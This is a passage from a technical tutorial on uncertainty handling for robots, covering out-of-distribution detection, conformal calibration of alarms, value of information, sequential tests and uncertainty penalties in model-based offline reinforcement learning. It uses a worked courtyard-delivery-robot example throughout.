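Chow's rule covers inputs that are hard to classify, such as a blurred photograph of a known surface. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) extends it to a system that also receives OOD inputs. The extended rule uses three penalties: c_in for rejecting an in-distribution input, c_out for accepting an OOD one, and 1 − c_in − c_out for accepting an in-distribution input and misclassifying it. The penalties also account for how common OOD inputs are.

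Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of x among in-distribution and OOD inputs, and let e(x) be the probability that the best answer is wrong if x is in-distribution. Accepting x contributes (1 − c_in − c_out) p_in(x) e(x) + c_out p_out(x) to the expected cost, while rejecting it contributes c_in p_in(x). Dividing both by p_in(x) gives the best rule, which is to reject when

(1 − c_in − c_out) e(x) + c_out p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c_in.

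When c_out = 0, this reduces to Chow's rule, and when c_in + c_out = 1, only the density ratio matters. In between, the evidence from the chance of error and from the density ratio adds up. For example, if c_in is 0.1 and c_out is 0.3, an input with a 5% chance of error is worth rejecting once the density ratio exceeds 0.23. At a 15% chance of error, a ratio of just over 0.03 is enough.

A fixed threshold on confidence cannot replace this rule. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that such a threshold can be arbitrarily bad when the OOD inputs belong to a class missing from the training data. Suppose a classifier is trained only on stone and gravel, and an image has a 9% chance of showing stone, 1% of gravel and 90% of ice. The classifier's probabilities for stone and gravel must add up to one, so it assigns stone 90%, the same as it would for an image with a 90% chance of showing stone and no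 chance of showing ice.

The density ratio is hard to estimate because p_out is usually unknown. Narasimhan and colleagues substituted existing detector scores for it. They tested the combined rule on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, mixed with various OOD images, and averaged its loss over different rejection rates. When the OOD images were pictures of house numbers, one version reduced the loss from 0.318 for confidence alone to 0.204. But adding a poor OOD score can make the rule worse than using confidence alone. The same version raised the loss from 0.350 to 0.461 on pictures of textures, probably because its OOD score responded poorly to them.

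*SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) proves that no method can reliably learn the best rule from in-distribution data alone without assumptions about the distributions, which agrees with the impossibility results of Fang and colleagues. The paper proposes recording unlabelled inputs during real use, some of which will be OOD, and training a second model to tell this mixture from the original training data. The courtyard robot would keep the images from its ordinary deliveries, including the unusual ones.

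### What a flag is worth in the courtyard

An accurate detector can still raise mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Assume that 2% of the courtyards the robot encounters have unfamiliar surfaces, and that crossing succeeds 98% of the time on familiar surfaces and 60% on unfamiliar ones. The detector flags 90% of unfamiliar surfaces and 5% of familiar ones. Assume also that flags and failures are independent within each class, so a flagged unfamiliar surface is no more dangerous than an unflagged unfamiliar one. In 10,000 deliveries, the robot should expect the following:

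| Surface | Deliveries | Failures if the robot always crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, flagged | 180 | 72 |
| Familiar, flagged | 490 | 9.8 |
| Unfamiliar, not flagged | 20 | 8 |
| Familiar, not flagged | 9,310 | 186.2 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged surfaces, about 27%, are unfamiliar. The failure rate is about 12% on flagged surfaces and about 2% on the rest. The robot should cross only when the risk is below 8%, so it should take the detour after a flag and cross otherwise. About 70% of the failures in the table still happen on unflagged surfaces, because familiar surfaces are much more common than unfamiliar ones.

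A flag is useful only if it changes what the robot does. Let a success be worth 1, the detour 0.6 and a failure −L, which makes the threshold 0.4/(1 + L). If L is below about 2.3, the threshold is above 12% and the robot should cross despite the flag. If L is above about 18, the threshold is below 2% and the robot should take the detour even without a flag. The flag therefore changes the best choice only when L is between about 2.3 and 18, as it is in the courtyard, where L is 4.

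The choice also depends on how common unfamiliar surfaces are. If they made up 1% of courtyards instead of 2%, the failure rate after a flag would be about 7.8%, just below the threshold, so the robot should ignore the detector. A designer rarely knows this share to within one percentage point, and it may change with the season.

The independence assumption could be wrong in either direction. A detector might flag a harmless new coating and miss ice that looks like wet stone, or it might respond to the features that make a surface slippery. In the worst case for these figures, every unflagged unfamiliar surface causes a failure and no flagged familiar one does. The failure rate after a flag is then 9.0%, so the courtyard robot should still take the detour. The range of L in which the flag matters would shrink to between about 3.5 and 16.

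The designer can also move the detector's threshold. A false alarm on a familiar surface lowers the average value from 9 for crossing to 6 for the detour, a loss of 3. Missing an unfamiliar surface lowers it from 6 for the detour to −10 for crossing, a loss of 16. The table compares the detector above with two other settings, whose rates are also assumptions. The last column shows how much the average value per delivery changes if the robot obeys every flag instead of always crossing.

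| Threshold | Unfamiliar surfaces flagged | Familiar surfaces flagged | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 1% | +0.19 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | +0.14 |
| Low | 97% | 20% | −0.28 |

The high threshold gives the best result, even though it misses three times as many unfamiliar surfaces as the middle one. The low threshold misses the fewest, but a robot using it would do worse than one with no detector.

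### Setting a false-alarm rate with conformal prediction

These calculations took the 5% false-alarm rate as given. Conformal prediction can set such a rate from held-out data, without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the version for detecting outliers:

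1. Choose a score that is higher for more suspicious inputs.
2. Compute it on n familiar inputs that played no part in training the model or the detector. These are the calibration data.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α and calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Use the k-th smallest calibration score as the threshold, and flag any new input that scores higher.

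Suppose nine familiar courtyards have scores of 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6 and 3.5, and the designer accepts a false-alarm rate of 20%. Then k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 2.6. If a tenth courtyard is also familiar, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The robot raises a false alarm only if that score ranks in the top two, so the false-alarm rate is 20%.

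The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the calibration inputs and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The number of calibration scores also limits how low α can go. A rate of 5% needs at least 19 scores and a rate of 1% needs at least 99, because with fewer the formula gives a rank beyond that of the largest score.

The same procedure can produce prediction sets. The score then measures how badly a candidate answer fits the model's output, and the set contains every answer whose score is at or below the threshold. With α = 0.1, the set contains the true answer at least 90% of the time. A large set indicates that the model is unsure. KnowNo, a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, uses set size to decide when to ask a person.

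Even for familiar inputs, the false-alarm rate α is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that a designer with an unlucky set may get too many false alarms in all later use. For example, with 19 scores and α = 0.05, the threshold is the largest score. If all 19 scores fall in the lower 90% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%, the real false-alarm rate is above 10%. Bates and colleagues give a stricter calibration that works for a chosen share of users, such as 95%, but detects fewer outliers.

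They also show that alarms based on the same calibration set are not independent. A standard method of pooling evidence from many inputs was meant to give false alarms 5% of the time. It gave them about 20% of the time when there were three times as many new inputs as calibration scores and both numbers were large. A robot that pools a day's images to check whether its surroundings have changed could have this problem.

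### Missed inputs have no such bound

Calibrating a threshold on familiar data limits false alarms but not the share of OOD inputs the detector misses. A detector that outputs random numbers would satisfy the 5% bound on familiar courtyards but flag only 5% of icy ones. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the guarantee holds for any score, but how useful the result is depends almost entirely on the score. In the courtyard example, calibration could justify the 5% figure but not the 90%.

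To limit how often a detector misses danger, a designer needs examples of unsafe situations. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) use such examples to calibrate a warning system so that it misses at most a fraction ε of unsafe situations. The method needs as few as 1/ε examples, or about 20 for a 5% miss rate, and they tested it on a driver-warning system and a robotic grasping task. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) used 25 unsafe quadcopter flights and found that adding safe flights reduced false alarms while keeping the bound on misses. But the bound applies only to dangers like those in the examples, so a designer who calibrates a detector on 20 falls on wet leaves still doesn't know how often it will miss ice.

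A designer can correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to the calibration scores from inputs that are now more common, using the ratio w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x). In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, half of the calibration scans come from infants, but infants make up only 5% of patients when the system is in use, so their scores should count for less. The method works only if the ratio is known and the relation between inputs and answers has not changed. It cannot help with a surface that never appears in the calibration data, because there are no scores from that surface to reweight.

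The guarantee weakens by a bounded amount under gradual drift. If the distribution behind each calibration point differs from the current one by at most 0.05 in total variation (the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event), coverage of 90% can fall to about 80%. A designer can discount older data to reduce the loss, but this lowers the effective number of examples. Nobody observes the size of the drift directly, so in practice the discount is a guess.

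### Adjusting the threshold during use

An agent that keeps observing outcomes can correct its threshold as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this for prediction sets. At each step t the agent builds a set using a working error rate αₜ, then observes the outcome. Let errₜ be 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 if it contained it. The update is

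αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target error rate and γ is a step size, 0.005 in their experiments. With α = 0.1, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

They prove a bound for any sequence of data, however the conditions change:

|average error over T steps − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T, so it guarantees average coverage within one percentage point of the target only after 18,100 steps. A larger γ shortens this period but makes the prediction sets fluctuate more. In tests, the adaptive method did better than this worst case. When county results from the 2020 US presidential election were predicted in order of time zone, a fixed method's coverage dropped sharply at each change of zone, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed near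 90%.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the standard one because it concerns only the average. A robot could make 1,000 predictions, miss on all 100 that involve ice and on none of the others, and still meet its 10% error target exactly. Gibbs and Candès state that their result on long-run averages gives no information about coverage at a single step. They do show that the error rate at a typical step stays close to the target if the shifts are small, but this does not cover a sudden patch of ice.

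The correction is also slow. Suppose the robot predicts its wheel slip with a fixed set of calibration scores, and every slip on ice is larger than any in that set. If the working rate αₜ starts at 0.1, the robot must miss 23 times in a row before the rate falls below zero. The method then outputs a set containing every possible outcome, which is always correct but doesn't help the robot choose an action.

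Finally, the update needs an outcome at every step. One-step prediction error meets this requirement because the next observation always arrives. The update is much less suited to deciding whether to cross a courtyard, because a robot that takes the detour never finds out whether crossing would have worked.

### False alarms over a whole run

So far each decision has involved one score, but a robot that checks its detector at every step of a crossing has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the rate is 1% per step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 steps is

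1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

If its steps were independent, the robot would interrupt about 87% of its routine crossings. Real steps are correlated because consecutive camera images look alike, and if the scores were perfectly correlated, the figure would be only 1%. A designer usually doesn't know where between these extremes a particular robot lies. Lowering the rate per step is not a good solution either. With independent steps, a 5% rate per run requires a rate of about 0.026% per step, and therefore nearly 4,000 calibration scores. Those scores would have to be exchangeable, and scores from the same run generally are not.

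The remedy is to calibrate on whole runs, by recording the highest score in each successful run and applying the conformal formula to these maxima. With 99 successful crossings and α = 0.05, k = ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest maximum. A new successful crossing then has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm anywhere in the run. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses this method for a two-armed robot and notes that only the runs have to be exchangeable, not the steps within them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) proves the same kind of bound for runs up to a fixed maximum length. The bound does not cover longer runs, because they have extra chances to raise an alarm.

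A single threshold for the whole run has a weakness when scores normally rise and fall. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, observe that their scores are often lowest at the start. A threshold high enough for the noisiest part of the task would miss a score that is alarming for the first few seconds. They therefore use a threshold that varies with time, as do Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*. One part of the successful runs gives the usual score μₜ at each step and a scale mₜ for how much it varies. For each remaining run, the designer computes

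D = maxₜ (sₜ − μₜ)/mₜ,

where sₜ is the score at step t. The conformal threshold q for D then gives an alarm whenever sₜ > μₜ + q mₜ. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) explains that taking the maximum before the quantile is what makes the bound apply to the whole run. Splitting the data matters too, because otherwise the width of the band would depend on the same runs as its centre.

Calibrating the threshold over a whole run makes brief warning signs harder to catch. Suppose the scores are independent and follow a bell curve on familiar ground. A false-alarm rate of 1% per step puts the threshold 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, while a rate of 5% per 200-step run puts it at about 3.5. If ice raises the score by 3 standard deviations, the lower threshold catches it within one step 75% of the time and the higher one only 32%. The higher threshold catches it within five steps 85% of the time,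 but by then the robot may be unable to turn back.

Combining two signals can also change the false-alarm rate. Römer and colleagues raise an alarm only when the observations look unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are highly uncertain, with both scores summed over a short window. If each signal has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per run, requiring both keeps the rate at or below 5%, whereas raising an alarm on either one could increase it to 10%. In five simulated and real environments, this combination was more accurate and faster than the methods they compared it with. It would still miss a case where the policy drives onto an unfamiliar surface with low uncertainty about its actions, because only the observation signal would respond.

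Published monitors often accept high false-alarm rates. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) averages its main results over α values of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, which allow false alarms in 15% to 25% of successful runs. It also tests on tasks missing from the calibration data, where the exchangeability assumption may not hold. *ReAP* (2026) uses a similar band that has no formal guarantee for a finite number of runs, and checks the false-alarm rate on separate runs instead. The courtyard robot needs the same check even with a formally valid threshold, because worn tyres or a drifting sensor can make its current runs differ from the calibration runs.

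## Waiting or looking again before acting

After a flag, the courtyard robot can gather more evidence about the surface before choosing between crossing and the detour. This is only worth doing if the evidence could change its choice.

### The value of another look

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by choosing after an observation instead of before it:

VOI = E_y[max over a of E(U given a, y)] − max over a of E(U given a)

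Here a is an action, U is its payoff, and y is what the agent might observe. In the first term the agent picks the best action for each possible observation, and in the second it has to pick one action now.

On a flagged surface the crossing fails about 12% of the time, so crossing is worth 3.9 on average and the detour is worth 6. A perfect look would let the robot cross whenever the crossing would succeed and take the detour otherwise. That is worth 9.5 on average, 3.5 more than taking the detour without looking.

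Now suppose the look is right 80% of the time, whether or not the surface is safe. It reports "safe" on 73% of flagged surfaces, and 3.4% of crossings after such a report fail, which is below the 8% threshold. The robot therefore crosses after a "safe" report and takes the detour after a warning, and the look adds 1.7. A look that is right 60% of the time adds nothing, because the risk is 8.5% even after a "safe" report and the robot would take the detour whatever it saw.

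| Accuracy of the look | Value added after a flag | Value added without a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |

The last column uses the 2% failure rate on unflagged surfaces. At that rate, an 80% accurate warning raises the risk to only 7.8%, so the robot would cross anyway. The detector therefore also helps the robot decide where a second look is worthwhile.

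These figures leave out the effect of delay. If the delay from each look reduces the payoff by 0.5, the 80% accurate look has a net value of 1.2 after a flag and −0.5 on an unflagged surface.

*Open-World Law-to-Action* (Mabrok, 2026) uses the same comparison in a simulated robot that opens doors, drawers and lids. The robot experiments on a part only if the expected gain in its chance of success outweighs the time and risk of the experiment. When told to open a drawer fully, the robot just pulls, because it will reach the end stop wherever that is. When told to open the drawer halfway, it first slides the drawer to the stop to measure the range. The robot is equally uncertain about the stop's position in both cases, but it needs to know the position only to find the halfway point.

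### When to stop looking

Evaluating looks one at a time can underestimate their value. One 60% accurate look adds no value after a flag, but two independent ones add 0.37, because two "safe" reports lower the risk to 5.8%. The robot therefore needs a rule for a series of looks.

The standard rule is the sequential probability ratio test, from Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. After n observations, the robot computes how much better they fit a failed crossing than a successful one:

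Λₙ = ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ given failure) / p(yᵢ given success)

The agent takes the detour once Λₙ reaches (1 − β)/α, crosses once Λₙ falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise looks again. α is the accepted chance of taking the detour when crossing would have worked, and β is the accepted chance of crossing when it will fail. The actual error rates generally only approximate α and β, because the last observation can move Λₙ past a threshold instead of exactly to it.

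If each look is 80% accurate, a warning multiplies Λₙ by 4 and a "safe" report divides it by 4. If α and β are both 1/17, or about 6%, the thresholds are 16 and 1/16. The robot then stops as soon as one kind of report leads the other by two. This takes 2.9 looks on average, while a robot that took a fixed number of looks would need five for about the same error rate. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

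In the courtyard, the payoffs determine which error rates to accept. If each look reduces the payoff by 0.5, the best rule is to stop at a lead of two. This rule yields 7.5 on average after these reductions, compared with 7.2 for a single look and 6 for going straight to the detour.

A robot in an unfamiliar home usually has no such likelihoods to multiply, and when it should stop looking is still an open problem. *When to Make a Decision* (da Silva Barros, Kerzel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to collect all the mugs in a room, which may miss some if it acts too soon and waste time if it explores for too long. The paper proposes an untested system that chooses between moving to a new viewpoint, handling an object, asking the user and starting the task. The robot would start once its confidence passed a set threshold, but a fixed threshold doesn't account for whether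 another look could still change the plan.

### The option value of waiting

A robot can also learn by waiting, for example until the sun moves off the glossy surface or another robot crosses it. Economists have studied this kind of waiting since the 1970s, originally for decisions about developing wild land. The founding papers are Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and an article by Henry, both from 1974.

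Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the basic model. A planner can develop a piece of land now or leave it, and development is permanent. By the next period the planner will know the benefits of each choice, B_dev and B_keep. The option value of leaving the land alone for now is

E[max(B_dev, B_keep)] − max(E[B_dev], E[B_keep]).

This has the same form as the value of information and, like it, can never be negative. But the planner gets it only by not developing in the first period, so Fisher calls it a conditional value of information.

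The option value can justify waiting even when acting now looks better than the alternative. Suppose a crossing has a 5% chance of failure and an expected value of 7.5, which is higher than the detour's. If waiting ten minutes would show for certain whether the surface is safe, the robot's expected value would rise to 9.8. The robot should then wait if the delay lowers that value by less than 2.3.

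Most of that gain comes from the crash being irreversible. If a robot that began to slip could always back out and take the detour, for a total of 5, crossing at once would be worth 9.75. Waiting would add only 0.05, because the robot could learn about the surface by trying it.

Waiting is justified only if the agent expects to learn something from it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. A robot whose camera cannot tell ice from stone only loses time by waiting in front of an unchanging scene.

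Waiting must also preserve the agent's options. In the OECD's example of climate policy, money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but the warming that builds up during a delay may also be irreversible. While the robot waits, wet stone may freeze or the delivery window may close. A hovering drone uses up the battery charge it needs to get home.

The original results cover decisions that are all-or-nothing or whose benefits rise in proportion to the investment. A robot can often commit partially, for example by choosing how far to roll onto the surface. Economists disagree about whether the prospect of learning more always favours caution then. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that it usually does, with two exceptions they consider unlikely to matter in practice.

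### Choosing what to observe

An agent that looks again before acting should look for evidence that distinguishes the cases it would treat differently. The survey *Active Visual Perception* (2025) uses this standard for choosing a viewpoint, which should improve the agent's next decision and not just give a clearer picture or reduce overall uncertainty.

When something blocks the view, moving the camera can help a lot. *WB-RSI* (2026) tested a humanoid robot on 20 arrangements in which the target started outside the camera's view. By turning and tilting at the waist, the robot located and verified 14 or 15 targets, depending on which AI model controlled it. Without this movement, it verified none. In *Learning to See While Learning to Act* (2026), a robot that adjusted its viewpoint while choosing its action found an object among bins every time. A robot with a fixed camera never found it,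 and the best competing view planner succeeded 26% of the time.

In other cases a better view of the same kind won't help, and the robot has to touch something. One of Mabrok's examples is a drawer that the robot must lift before it slides. When the robot pushes upwards, weight and friction both resist it, and repeating the push can't show how much each contributes. If the robot attributes all the resistance to friction, the force it plans for lowering the drawer will be too small by twice the weight. A short downward movement distinguishes the two, because it reverses the direction of friction but not of weight.

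The courtyard robot could put one wheel on the surface and spin it gently. Suppose this test is right 95% of the time. If it carried no risk, it would add 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the 80% accurate look. But the wheel might slide and tip the robot over. If both cause the same delay, the wheel test is better only if the chance of tipping over during the test is below about 2.8%.

A failure that destroys an agent also ends its search for evidence. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026) studies robots that explore hazardous places where they may be destroyed. A planner that simply adds up the information expected along a path will overrate dangerous paths, because the robot may not survive to collect all of it.

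### When a better view makes the robot worse

In theory, information that takes no time or resources to gather cannot hurt an agent that interprets it correctly, because the agent can always ignore it. *Look Before You Act* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when the agent misinterprets it.

They worked with π0.5, a policy that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements, on 40 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. A separate module moved the camera on the robot's wrist to get a better view of the target, and π0.5 then took over. Because the camera is on the wrist, a new view also means a new arm position. The experiment compared three conditions, with the arm's starting position shifted at random in all of them:

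- With no extra look, the robot succeeded in 46.3% of attempts.
- With the extra look and an unchanged policy, it succeeded in 11.5%.
- With the extra look and a policy retrained to start from such views, it succeeded in 72.7%.

The better view had put the policy in a situation unlike its training data. To retrain it, Geng and colleagues moved the camera the way the module would in use, brought the arm back to a nearby point in a recorded demonstration, and replayed the demonstration from there. They kept only the successful attempts.

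Retraining on more varied views worked less well than retraining on the views the module chose. On one group of ten tasks, policies trained on random views and on broadly shifted ones succeeded in 58.0% and 61.4% of attempts, respectively, against 78.2% for the policy trained on the module's chosen views. The final view also has to match the training views fairly closely. When random errors of about 10 centimetres shifted the final camera position, success fell to 42.6%, below the 48.0% of the original policy with no extra look.

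Tests on real robot arms gave a similar result. When an object partly or mostly hid an apple, the standard policy succeeded in 35 of 90 trials, the same policy with an extra look succeeded in 17, and the retrained policy succeeded in 83.

The extra look did not help when the first view was already good. From the benchmark's normal starting positions, the standard policy succeeded in 96.8% of attempts, and the retrained policy with the extra look succeeded in 96.6%. Adding the look without retraining still cut success to 48.0%.

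Moving the camera can also bring an input closer to the training data. The robot in *SID* (2026) moves its hand-mounted camera until the target appears where it did in training, and it did significantly better than a robot with a fixed camera. This corrects an unusual angle or distance, but a surface the robot has never encountered stays unfamiliar from every viewpoint.

### Repeated faults and late answers

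Wald's test, in the form used above, multiplies the evidence from each look, which is correct only if the looks' errors are independent. Photographs taken from one spot share glare and blind spots. Suppose a robot looks at a flagged surface seven times, each look is 60% accurate, and every result is "safe". If the errors are independent, the risk has fallen to 0.8% and the robot should cross. If all seven looks repeat one error, they provide only as much evidence as one look, and the risk is still 8.5%. A robot that assumed independence would grow more confident with each photograph and cross when it should take the detour.

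When a drawer won't open, it may be jammed, or a catch the robot hasn't noticed may be holding it. Mabrok proves that pulling the drawer and moving the other known parts can never distinguish the two, because the results would be the same either way. The robot has to look for the catch. But one look from its head camera revealed a missed catch only 28% of the time. With Mabrok's figures, it would take ten looks that find nothing to lower the probability of a hidden catch from 84% to below 20%, and a 30-second task rarely leaves time for that. Even so, letting the robot look again raised its successes in mixed scenes from 284 to 329 of 366 tasks.

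The answer can also come too late to use. Mabrok's robot sends each new picture to a vision-language model, which may take several seconds to reply. With all 30 seconds left, a look is worthwhile once the probability of a hidden catch passes about 21%. If the robot asks after 10 seconds and the reply takes another 10, the threshold rises to 58%, because only 10 seconds remain to act on the reply. The robot keeps working while it waits, which reduces the loss. A later section covers plans that branch on a future observation.

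The scene may also change between looking and acting. Geng and colleagues' robot chooses its viewpoint once, before it touches anything, so it does not look again if an object later gets in the way. An observation of ice on a cold evening may stay accurate for hours, but an observation of a gap in a crowd is out of date within a second or two.

### Trusting the model instead of the sensor

When a new observation conflicts with the model's forecast, the observation may be wrong instead of the forecast, for example because of glare or a failing camera. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can discard observations that are too surprising under its world model.

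They measure surprise by how far an observation x_t changes the model's belief about the current latent state z_t:

surprise = KL[q(z_t given h_t, x_t) ‖ p(z_t given h_t)]

Here h_t summarises the history, p is the belief before the observation and q is the belief after it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. In simulated driving tasks, surprise rose as the experimenters added more noise to the sensors.

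An agent with several sensors first calculates the surprise from each sensor alone. It then switches them off one after another, starting with the most surprising, and keeps the combination with the lowest surprise. Missing sensors would raise an ordinary world model's surprise, so training includes random gaps in the sensor data. In the driving simulator CARLA, with up to five sensors failing, this agent scored higher than the alternatives, while the unmodified agent's score often fell to around zero or below. The experiments always left at least one sensor intact.

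An agent with only one sensor can't switch to another, so it checks how badly its model reconstructs each image. If the error is more than five standard deviations above the normal average, the agent ignores the image and continues from the state its model predicts. If the noise is milder, it cleans up the image and uses it. When a usable image returns, the agent realigns its internal state with it. On a four-lane driving task, this method scored highest for all five kinds of image corruption. It also raised the average quality score of video generated by Cosmos, a world model, from 0.755 to 0.810 when noise affected three quarters of the input frames.

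Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried a classifier trained to recognise images with random pixel noise. With 75% of the images corrupted, it scored 572 on the driving task under that noise but −578 under glare, which it had not learned to recognise. Using surprise to reject images scored 242 under noise and 100 under glare. A designer who cannot list every fault in advance may prefer to reject images by surprise, because its scores varied less.

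An agent can safely rely on its predictions only for a short time, because the predicted state gradually drifts from the real one. Berger and colleagues found that the predicted state can look familiar even as it drifts. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest using that short time to do something cautious, such as pulling over.

### Telling a faulty sensor from a changed world

Discarding surprising observations is dangerous when the world has changed and the sensor is right. On ice, the courtyard robot's wheels will slip more than its model predicts, and a robot that rejects the reading as noise will keep driving. A high surprise score shows that the model and the sensor disagree, but not which one is wrong.

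Zollicoffer and colleagues ran a small test in the video game Crafter in which they turned the grass yellow, added disguised enemies and made some normally harmless cows attack the player. Switching off the most surprising displays, such as a map or a danger chart, appeared to help. But all the displays came from one game view, and the researchers treat the test as outside the study's main scope. The test doesn't establish that an agent can safely ignore a cow that has started to attack.

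To tell a real change from a sensor fault, the agent needs an observation that is more likely in one case than in the other. As before, 2% of courtyards have unfamiliar surfaces. Suppose the camera has a fault in another 1%, and either problem produces a strange image. A strange image then comes from a real change two times out of three. Suppose also that a gentle wheel test slips on half of the unfamiliar surfaces and on 5% of the familiar ones. If the wheel slips, the odds of a real change rise from 2:1 to 20:1. If it grips, they fall to about even.

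The second sensor should work on a different principle from the first. Fog affects every camera on the robot at once, so agreement among the cameras is little evidence that they are right, but fog doesn't affect a wheel sensor. A real change may also appear in only one sensor. For example, if only the wheel sensor detects ice that looks like stone, a rule that always trusted the majority would dismiss the only correct reading.

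A robot can also learn more by moving. When it turns its camera, a smear on the lens stays in the same part of the image, while a puddle in the courtyard shifts. The robot can also check whether its own action worked as intended. In Mabrok's early tests, the simulated robot's grip sometimes slipped, which led it to treat unlocked doors as jammed. Mabrok fixed this by measuring the force at the wrist and counting a failed pull as evidence of a lock only to the extent that enough force had reached the door.

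If none of these checks is available, the robot should not assume that either source is right. It can reasonably continue on the forecast when a brief sensor fault is much more likely than a change in the world and the next few actions are easy to undo. Neither condition holds at the edge of a glossy courtyard, so the robot should stay off the surface while it finds out which source is right.

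## Changing the plan or letting it branch

If a robot flags its forecast as unreliable and replans with the same model and scoring rule, it will probably get the same plan or another with the same fault. To get a better plan, the robot needs to score plans differently, aim for a different goal, or leave some later actions open until it has observed more.

### Why a search finds the model's errors

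The more plans a planner compares, the more its model tends to overestimate the one it picks. Suppose every plan is worth 6, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The highest score among 10 plans will average about 9.1, among 100 about 11.0, and among 1,000 about 12.5.

Unfamiliar plans make this worse because the model's errors on them are usually larger. Suppose 100 plans stay on familiar paving and are each worth 7, and the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.5. Another 100 plans cross an unfamiliar surface and are each worth 2, and the errors on those have a standard deviation of 4. The highest score will be about 8.3 among the familiar plans and about 12.0 among the unfamiliar ones, so the search will nearly always choose a plan worth 2.

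Researchers call this model exploitation. It is a particular problem in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from recorded data and cannot correct its mistakes by trying things out. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies for four simulated walking and running robots inside a learned model. Without a safeguard, the policies for three of the robots could quickly get worse in the real simulator after a few hundred rounds of training.

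### Penalising uncertain plans

One remedy is to lower a plan's score wherever the model is uncertain. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the predicted reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The formula comes from a bound on how much a policy's predicted total reward can exceed its real one. Let η(π) be the real total for a policy π, with rewards t steps away multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1, and let η̂(π) be the total the model predicts. At each step, the model may predict a next state that is better or worse than the true one. If G(s, a) is the resulting difference in expected future reward, then

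η̂(π) − η(π) = γ Ê[G(s, a)],

where Ê adds up the discounted values of G along the model's own rollouts. If u is large enough that |G| never exceeds c·u for some constant c, then setting λ = γc gives

η(π) ≥ Ê[r(s, a) − λu(s, a)].

The penalised total is therefore a lower bound on the real total. Yu and colleagues also prove that the policy with the best penalised total has a real total of at least η(π) − 2λÊ[u] for every policy π. That policy should do about as well as the one that collected the data, because the model is usually accurate in the situations the data-collecting policy visits, so u is small there.

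The guarantee requires a true upper bound on the model's error, which is rarely available. It can also make the penalty very large. If rewards never exceed 1 and γ is 0.99, λ is 99 in one version of the bound, so a model error of 0.01 cancels almost all of the maximum reward for a step. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ by hand and replace u with the largest standard deviation predicted by any network in an ensemble. They say this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. It also includes aleatoric uncertainty, so a robot whose model predicts exactly how often it slips on wet stone could still receive a penalty for crossing it.

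The penalty did help in tasks that required new behaviour. In one test, the data came from a simulated cheetah learning to run, but the new task also rewarded jumping. The best recorded run would have scored 1,809, a policy trained in the model without the penalty scored 2,971, and MOPO scored 4,017. In another test, a four-legged robot that had learned to run straight ahead had to run at an angle. MOPO scored 2,531, and the version without the penalty scored 14. MOPO did less well on data from a single half-trained policy, possibly because the recorded actions were too similar to teach the model much.

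### Stopping the rollout at unknown states

Kidambi and colleagues use a fixed limit instead of a gradual penalty. Their method, MOReL, trains several models and measures the largest difference between any two of their predictions, fᵢ and fⱼ:

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖.

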